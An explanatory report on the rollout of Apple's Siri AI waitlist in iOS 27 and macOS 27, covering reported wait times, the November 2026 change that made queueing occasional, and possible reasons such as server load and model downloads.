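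The test versions also suggest that Macs had a waitlist at the public release. According to 9to5Mac, the first macOS 27 beta had a waitlist just as the first iOS 27 beta did, and beta 7 still contained a waitlist message written for Macs. For Macs to have launched without one, Apple would have had to remove it in the last three weeks of testing while keeping the one on the iPhone. It is therefore very likely that iPhones, iPads and Macs all had a waitlist, though none of these sources describes a particular Mac or iPad owner waiting in September.

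Someone with both an iPhone and a Mac may have had to wait twice. The server address in beta 7 identifies a device, which suggests a separate place in the queue for each one. But Vikhyat's guide *Siri AI not showing on your iPhone?*, written after the release, refers to Apple approving "your account". If approval was per device, anyone who got Siri AI on an older phone and then bought an iPhone 18 Pro, which Apple unveiled on 9 September, would have had to join the waitlist again.

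### What a new user did and saw

A new user opened the Siri section of Settings and tapped "Try Siri AI (Beta)". This put the user on the waitlist, and the download began when the wait ended, according to the Japanese site Danshi Hack, which described Apple's support document as it stood before November. Setup also involved choosing a voice, recording the user's own voice so that Siri could recognize it, and reviewing the privacy settings. In the BGR article *How Long Does The New Siri AI Take To Activate*, deCourville (2026) names the same button and adds that some people had to turn Siri on first.

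Vikhyat describes slightly different screens. In that guide, the user taps "Try New Siri", "Join Waitlist" and then "Continue", and the settings page changes to "Joined Waiting List". Testers saw the first two labels in June, and the guide credits its picture of the process to another site, Cult of Mac, so some of its details may come from a beta. "Try Siri AI (Beta)" is more likely to be the wording in the finished system, since Apple's instructions used it.

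Many people could not join the waitlist because their language was not yet supported or because they had an older phone, going back to the iPhone 11, that runs iOS 27 but not Siri AI. Vikhyat recommends switching Siri's language to US English, and says several users found that this made the waitlist button appear and gave them access sooner. The switch could plausibly make the button appear on a phone set to an unsupported language, but the claim that it shortens the wait has no better support than the tricks testers tried in June.

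Vikhyat also suggests changing the phone's region to the United States. That may not have been enough, because Danshi Hack notes that Apple also had conditions for the region of the user's Apple Account, which the phone's region setting does not change.

The old Siri remained available during the wait. On a Mac, the new assistant is part of Spotlight, the built-in search tool, so a waiting user probably had the old Spotlight too. Spotlight went back to its earlier design for people who had Siri AI and turned it off, according to Andrew Cunningham's review of macOS Golden Gate for Ars Technica. Those people could use the old Siri, which Apple now called "Siri Classic", or no Siri at all. The review is one of several that Tsai (2026) collected in *Siri AI Ships (But Still Beta)* nine days after the release.

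After Apple admitted a device, the user still had to wait for the AI models to download. Howard Oakley, whom Tsai also quotes, measured the models on Macs and found that they could take up as little as 10GB but more often took up around 30GB. If all of that had to be downloaded at 100 megabits per second, 10GB would take about 13 minutes and 30GB about 40 minutes. The download could therefore account for a noticeable part of a two-hour wait, but not for a wait of several days on a reasonably fast connection.

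### Testers who already had Siri AI

People who used Siri AI in the betas probably kept it. In August, pdfu told a worried tester to expect this, and early reviews are consistent with it. Ivan Mehta of TechCrunch wrote on release day about using Siri repeatedly for complex requests in iOS 27. David Pogue ran 125 tests on the final version within days of its release. The passages Tsai quotes from them do not mention a new wait.

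Reviewers' experiences are imperfect evidence, however. Mehta's article came out on the same day as the finished system, so it probably draws on the beta, and Apple may have given some journalists access outside the queue. It is also unclear whether testers still waiting on 14 September kept their places ahead of the public or Apple started a new queue.

### Checking the August predictions

On 24 August, MacRumors had predicted a queue at launch, a message that Apple could adjust from its servers, a clear estimate of the wait, and a notification when Siri AI was ready. There was a queue on the first day, as every news site that covered the beta 7 code had suggested. PhoneArena was right to expect it, but eWeek's more cautious wording better matched what anyone outside Apple knew in August.

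Apple very probably kept the notification as well. Vikhyat says that Apple notifies users once it has approved their request, and that the "Joined Waiting List" label then disappears from Settings. This account may partly repeat what testers had seen in June, and the guide does not quote anyone who received a notification in September. But Apple had promised one since the first beta, and none of the September reports contradicts it.

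It is harder to tell whether Apple used the server message. Users could not easily have recognized it, because in August the server's text was almost the same as the text built into macOS. Confirming it would require a photograph of the full message from September or a record of what Apple's server was sending then, and the September coverage includes neither.

The code may well have remained in the finished systems. On 23 September, in a passage that Tsai quotes, MacRumors reported that pdfu had also found the system behind Siri AI in the newly released HomePod software, under the name "Linwood". The name of the beta 7 message also includes "Linwood", so Apple was evidently still using that name in released software. This makes it more likely that the message was still there too, but it does not show that anyone's device fetched it.

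No published evidence shows that Apple gave users an estimated waiting time. On 26 September, twelve days after the release, deCourville wrote that people joining the waitlist were told they would have to wait but that it was "unclear for how long". Vikhyat calls the "Joined Waiting List" label the only confirmation a user gets before approval, but his guide may rely on beta screens, so deCourville's remark is the stronger evidence.

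The behaviour of people in the queue fits this account. They were asking one another on Reddit how long they had waited, which would have been less useful if their phones had shown an estimated wait. One who had spoken to Apple said the representative could neither look at the waitlist nor provide any more information about it. Apple could have had estimates that its support staff did not see, but this user had evidently not found one on their own phone either.

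Apple probably did not give people on the waitlist in general the clear estimate that MacRumors had expected, since the guides written to help them did not mention one. Some users might still have seen a date or a number of days that nobody reported.

### How long the public waited

Most of the published figures for September come from deCourville's article. Its summary gives waits of a few hours to nearly a week, but its text gives "a couple of hours to several weeks". Both ranges are based on few individual reports.

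| Reported wait | Where deCourville found it |
|---|---|
| A couple of hours | Posts online, not identified further |
| More than 24 hours | Reddit |
| Up to 48 hours | Reddit |
| Six days | One post on Apple's support forum |
| Several weeks | Posts online, not identified further |

The longest figure cannot be right for someone who first joined after the public release, because even a person who signed up on 14 September had waited only twelve days when the article appeared. The posts might have come from beta testers who joined in the summer, or the phrase might be imprecise. "Nearly a week" is the safer upper figure because it matches the six-day report, though that report is a single case.

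The article names two Reddit discussions and one thread on Apple's forum. It does not count how many people reported each wait, and those people are not a representative sample of iPhone owners. One of the Reddit discussions has a title about waiting 24 hours, so it probably over-represents slow cases, as the June threads did. The figures show that some waits lasted one or two days, but not that such waits were typical.

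deCourville suggests that indexing was probably one reason for the six-day wait. While it is under way, Settings shows a banner reading "Optimizing Search and Siri". But in June some testers had got off the waitlist before indexing finished, and one in *Wait Time for Siri AI waitlist* had concluded that the two were unrelated. Unfinished indexing might have made Siri AI less useful after it arrived, and some people may have counted that time as part of the wait.

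### Comparison with the June waits

The September waits look shorter than those in the first betas, when many testers reported one to two weeks. Part of the difference could come from when people collected the figures. The one-to-two-week range appeared in August, when even long waits that began in June could have ended. BGR published its article while the public queue was still moving, too early to include anyone who had joined at the release and waited two weeks.

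A fairer comparison uses only the first twelve days of each queue. By that point in June, several developers had written that they had been waiting 9 to 12 days without getting access. The longest specific wait in deCourville's article is six days. This is some evidence that Apple admitted the public faster, but deCourville looked at three discussions and could easily have missed people who were still waiting.

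A shorter wait would not mean that the public queue was smaller, because the wait also depends on how quickly Apple admits people. To use invented numbers, if 200,000 testers joined in June and Apple admitted 20,000 a day, the last would have waited ten days. If 50 million people joined in September and Apple admitted 10 million a day, the last would have waited only five days, even though the queue was 250 times as long. Apple has not published the queue size or admission rate for either period, so the waits alone cannot show how demand or server capacity changed.

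### October

Wankhede's *Why is there a waitlist for Siri AI in iOS 27?* (2026), published on 21 September, reported that the waitlist was still slowing the rollout a week after the release. Almost no waiting times were published after deCourville's article of 26 September. Waits may have shortened in October as the first rush passed, but the available reports give no October figures to confirm this. Apple had already changed its policy when AppleInsider's *Siri AI waitlist is (mostly) a thing of the past* (2026) reported instant access on 6 November.

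On 26 October Apple made Siri AI available in more languages, so people who had been ineligible in September could now ask for access. By then, more than a month after the first English-speaking users joined, Apple had had time to clear much of the original queue, but many of the new users may have joined at once.

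## The November change and the reasons for the waitlist

In early November 2026 Apple stopped putting every new Siri AI user on the waitlist. The change appeared in a revision of support document 127893, which explains how to get the assistant. Under the earlier version, as Danshi Hack describes it, every user was put on the waitlist before the download began. Under the new version, the download starts automatically, and Apple uses the waitlist only when demand is high. The steps in Settings have not changed.

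The date of the revision is slightly uncertain. iTouch.hu gives 2 November, while Danshi Hack, a Japanese site, gives both 2 and 3 November. Danshi Hack links to the Japanese version of the document, so the time difference may explain the second date, since it is already 3 November in Japan for most of the working day on 2 November in California.

AppleInsider tested the new policy on the morning of Friday 6 November and got "instant access". This shows that Apple was following its new instructions in at least one case, but a single test can't show that everyone was getting immediate access. The site also reports Apple's warning that wait times may vary when the waitlist is in use.

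The test doesn't show when the change took effect. Apple could have started admitting people without a wait days or weeks before it revised the document, and nobody seems to have published a comparable test from October.

"Instant" is also surprising because the feature needs several gigabytes of model data. AppleInsider may have meant only that there was no queue before the download. The device may also have already had much of the data, since other Apple Intelligence features use on-device models too.

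### Why "removed" goes too far

Several headlines made the change sound complete, including *Apple Removes Siri AI Waitlist in iOS 27, Making Access Easier* (Vegvari, 2026). That iPhone in Canada article says Apple "quietly removed" the waitlist, but also that waitlists may temporarily return when demand is high. It relied on a 9to5Mac report from 4 November, whose web address ends with "with one exception".

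*iPhone users no longer have to wait in line for Siri AI* (Chawake, 2026) has a similar mismatch between its headline and its summary. The headline rules out any wait, but the summary more accurately says that Apple dropped the "mandatory" waitlist. AppleInsider put "(mostly)" in its headline, and iTouch.hu's headline says the waitlist applies only during periods of high demand.

Apple kept the waitlist but no longer requires everybody to join it. Anyone who turns on Siri AI at a busy time could still have to wait, and Apple has not said how high demand must be before it starts using the waitlist again. None of the November reports links the change to a software update, so Apple could probably reverse it without one.

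The November coverage, which ends with Danshi Hack's article of 9 November, does not mention the waitlist returning. It is unclear whether Apple has used it again since then. A waitlist that lasted a few hours, or affected only some countries, could easily have gone unreported. Apple would be most likely to use it on days when many people set up new devices, such as Christmas, or when Siri AI eventually reaches iPhones in the European Union.

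The change did not help people who were ineligible. According to *Get started with the next generation of Apple Intelligence*, Apple still requires the device and Siri to use the same supported language, and changing Siri's language can make Apple Intelligence unavailable until the new language has finished downloading. Vikhyat had recommended changing the language, among other tricks, to get through the waitlist sooner. After early November, doing so was more likely to cause a delay than to end one, unless the old language was unsupported.

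### Load on Apple's servers

None of the published explanations for the waitlist comes from Apple. A week after the public release, Wankhede was still asking in an Engadget headline why Apple had a waitlist, which slowed the rollout. By then, journalists and forum members had attributed it to the load on Apple's servers and the volume of downloads. Apple may also have wanted to test an unfinished feature gradually.

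Siri AI divides its work between the device and Apple's Private Cloud Compute servers. In a comment under MacRumors' August article, pdfu wrote that the waitlist helped Apple to manage traffic to these servers, "which are involved in most non-basic Siri AI requests". Each person Apple admits therefore adds to the servers' load for as long as they use the assistant, and a waitlist lets Apple control how quickly that load grows.

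In late August 9to5Mac suggested that Apple had "likely" used the beta waitlist to see how much testers used the assistant and estimate how much server capacity it would need. If Apple knows how many people it has admitted, it can measure the load per person and scale it up. With invented numbers, if 100,000 testers produce 500 requests a second at the busiest time of day, ten million users who behaved the same way would produce 50,000. That estimate could be too high, since people who install test software to try a new assistant probably use it more than the average iPhone owner does.

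The German site MacTechNews argued in *Warteliste für Siri AI jetzt mit prognostizierter Zeitspanne bis zur Freischaltung* (2026) that Apple wanted to avoid further bad experiences after a two-year delay, and that overloaded servers would give new users a poor first impression of Siri AI. This motive is plausible because admitting too many people at once could make the assistant slow or unreliable for everyone, including those who already had it, whereas people in the queue still have the old Siri.

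eWeek wrote on 26 August that the waitlist "doesn't prove that Apple is running short of computing capacity" and that Apple had not given a shortage as the reason. A company with plenty of servers might still admit people gradually, because it cannot know in advance how many will sign up or how often they will use the feature. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether the waitlist was a precaution or a response to a real shortage.

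Apple came closest to supporting the server explanation in the November document, which ties the waitlist to periods of high demand. This implies that the waitlist is meant to manage demand, but in the published accounts of the document, Apple does not say whether it means demand for server time or for downloads. iTouch.hu writes that Apple made the change after testing for two months how much load its servers could take. It cites no statement from Apple, and the revision came seven weeks after the public release, so the claim may be only a reasonable guess based on those dates.

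Reliance on servers alone does not explain the waitlist. Apple's new photo-editing tools and rebuilt Image Playground also rely at least partly on server models, yet Apple says the new Apple Intelligence features come automatically with the 27.0 updates on eligible devices. It describes separately how to get Siri AI. Siri AI may have needed a waitlist because people talk to an assistant many times a day but edit or generate images only occasionally. Apple has published no usage figures that would confirm this.

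### The volume of downloads

In the same comment, pdfu gave downloads as the first reason for the waitlist and added the point about servers in a later edit. pdfu wrote that each device had to download "10GB+" of model data to run Siri AI and other features. If Apple let everybody in at once, the downloads would all start at about the same time.

If a million devices each download 10GB, the total is 10 petabytes. To spread those downloads evenly over one day, Apple would have to send about 0.93 terabits a second, which is the combined capacity of 9,300 home connections at 100 megabits a second each.

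Apple's figures provide a rough check on pdfu's. Apple asks for up to 14GB of free storage on devices that can run the larger on-device model, and up to 8GB on other supported iPhones, iPads and Macs. These are maximums for everything in Apple Intelligence, and they measure storage, which can exceed the download size if Apple compresses the data. pdfu's figure is plausible for a recent high-end iPhone but looks too high for an iPhone 15 Pro, at least by the figures Apple was giving in early November.

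| Data per device | Where the figure comes from | Total for a million devices | Average rate over one day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8GB | Apple's storage maximum for most supported devices | 8 petabytes | 0.74 terabits a second |
| 10GB | pdfu's comment | 10 petabytes | 0.93 terabits a second |
| 14GB | Apple's storage maximum for newer, more powerful devices | 14 petabytes | 1.30 terabits a second |
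| 30GB | Howard Oakley's higher measurement on Macs | 30 petabytes | 2.78 terabits a second |

The figure in the last row is probably larger than the actual download. Oakley measured the space the models took up on Macs, and Apple notes that storage can temporarily exceed its stated maximum around a software update, while the device downloads new models before deleting the old ones. Two full 14GB sets would take up 28GB, close to what Oakley found. This is only a possible explanation, since many Macs would have had an older, smaller set before the update.

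The rate in the busiest hours would also be higher than the daily average. If all one million owners downloaded their 10GB within the same four hours of the evening, the rate would be six times as high, or about 5.6 terabits a second. If Apple instead admitted them evenly over a week, the average would fall to 0.13 terabits a second. A waitlist is an effective way to flatten such a peak, and it saves more capacity as the number of people grows. For 50 million devices, also an invented number, the average would be about 46 terabits a second over one day and 6.6 over a week.

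But Apple regularly sends out files of this size without a queue. Das Gupta, in *Apple Releases iOS 27 Developer Beta with New Siri*, put the first iOS 27 beta at about 9.4GB, nearly as much as pdfu's figure for the models. Every developer who joined the waitlist on an iPhone in June had just downloaded that beta, which Apple was able to deliver on the day of the keynote. Another 10GB each is therefore unlikely to be the reason some of them waited nearly two weeks.

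The download explanation fits September better. Millions of people were installing iOS 27 in the same few days, and downloading a model right after might have doubled the traffic for each eligible phone. The waitlist would have moved some of the model downloads to a quieter time. But a delay of several hours or a day would have achieved much of the same effect, and some people reported waiting up to six days.

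The waitlist also may not have held back all the model data. iPhone in Canada and Vikhyat both say the models downloaded only after Apple approved a request. But iPhones in the European Union have the new Apple Intelligence features without Siri AI, so they must be able to download whatever models those features need without going through Siri's waitlist. If an ordinary iPhone in the United States did the same in September, it would already have had part of its 8 or 14GB of model data while its owner waited, and the calculation above would overstate how much traffic Apple could control with the waitlist.

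Apple has never confirmed the download explanation. The November wording fits it, because each device downloads most of the data only once, so traffic falls after the launch rush and Apple would need a queue only for occasional surges. The wording fits the server explanation just as well, since Apple may have added servers by November or found that people used Siri AI less than it had planned for.

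### Gradual testing of an unfinished feature

Apple may also have been cautious because Siri AI was a beta. In June, iPhone in Canada called the waitlist a "cautious rollout strategy". In November, Danshi Hack wrote that Apple had adopted it to widen access in stages, though this describes how any waitlist works more than why Apple wanted one.

Starting with a small group limits the damage a fault can do before somebody notices it. A fault that affects one user in a thousand would affect about 100 people in a group of 100,000, probably enough for Apple to find it. If Apple had already admitted 50 million people, the same fault would affect about 50,000. Apple has more reason than usual to be careful with an assistant that can read someone's messages and act inside apps.

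This explanation fits the June waits quite well, because the assistant was new, the testers had agreed to use unfinished software, and Apple had little reason to hurry. By September it is less convincing as the main reason, because thousands of developers and public testers had presumably been using Siri AI for up to three months. Ordinary users might still have found problems that testers had missed, for example on phones with years of messages and photos.

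Apple has not confirmed this explanation either, and the November change weakens it. Siri AI was still in beta when Apple stopped requiring everyone to queue, so beta status alone did not require a waitlist. The new condition for queueing also concerns demand, but if Apple mainly wanted to limit the damage from faults, it would have more reason to bring back the queue after a bad update than when demand is high.

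Apple may have had different reasons at different times. Gradual testing and measuring server load could have mattered most in June, when there were few downloads. In September, downloads and server traffic would both have risen sharply within a few days. Server load is the only one of the three reasons that explains every stage reasonably well, from the long waits in a small beta to a queue that Apple now uses only when demand is high. But this is an inference from how well the explanation fits, and a statement from Apple could settle the question.

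### Daily limits for people already admitted

Apple also controls the load on its servers with daily limits on features that rely on server models, and the November change left these limits in place. They apply to Siri AI too, and restrict how much a person can do with it after getting off the waitlist. Someone who reaches the limit does not go back on the waitlist, and should regain full use of the feature when the limit resets.

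Together, the two controls cap the daily load from users at the number of people admitted multiplied by the daily limit for each. As an invented example, if Apple admitted 10 million people and allowed each of them 50 server requests a day, it would handle at most 500 million requests a day. Apple could halve this maximum by admitting half as many people or by cutting the limit to 25. A real limit is more complicated than a count of requests.

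Apple says the limits may vary with the feature, the complexity of the request, "system demand" and its own policies. A person may therefore reach a limit sooner when making complex requests or when demand is high. Vikhyat points out that a feature can stop working for this reason without the phone being faulty. Requests that the device handles alone should not count toward the limits, since Apple applies them to features that use server models.

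The mention of system demand is also indirect evidence for the server explanation. Here Apple openly says that it limits server use of Siri AI according to how busy the system is, which it has not said as clearly about the waitlist. Apple evidently thinks it has to manage server capacity for Siri AI, though it may have introduced the waitlist for another reason.

When demand for Siri AI rises, Apple can make new users wait, which protects access for existing users, or it can admit them and lower the daily limits, which restricts all heavy users. Flexible limits may have made it easier for Apple to stop requiring the waitlist in November, although Apple has not said so.

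Apple also plans to raise the usage limits for paying customers, but in early November it still described this as a future change. Apple mentioned only the usage limits when describing paid access, and did not promise that paying customers could skip the waitlist if it returned.
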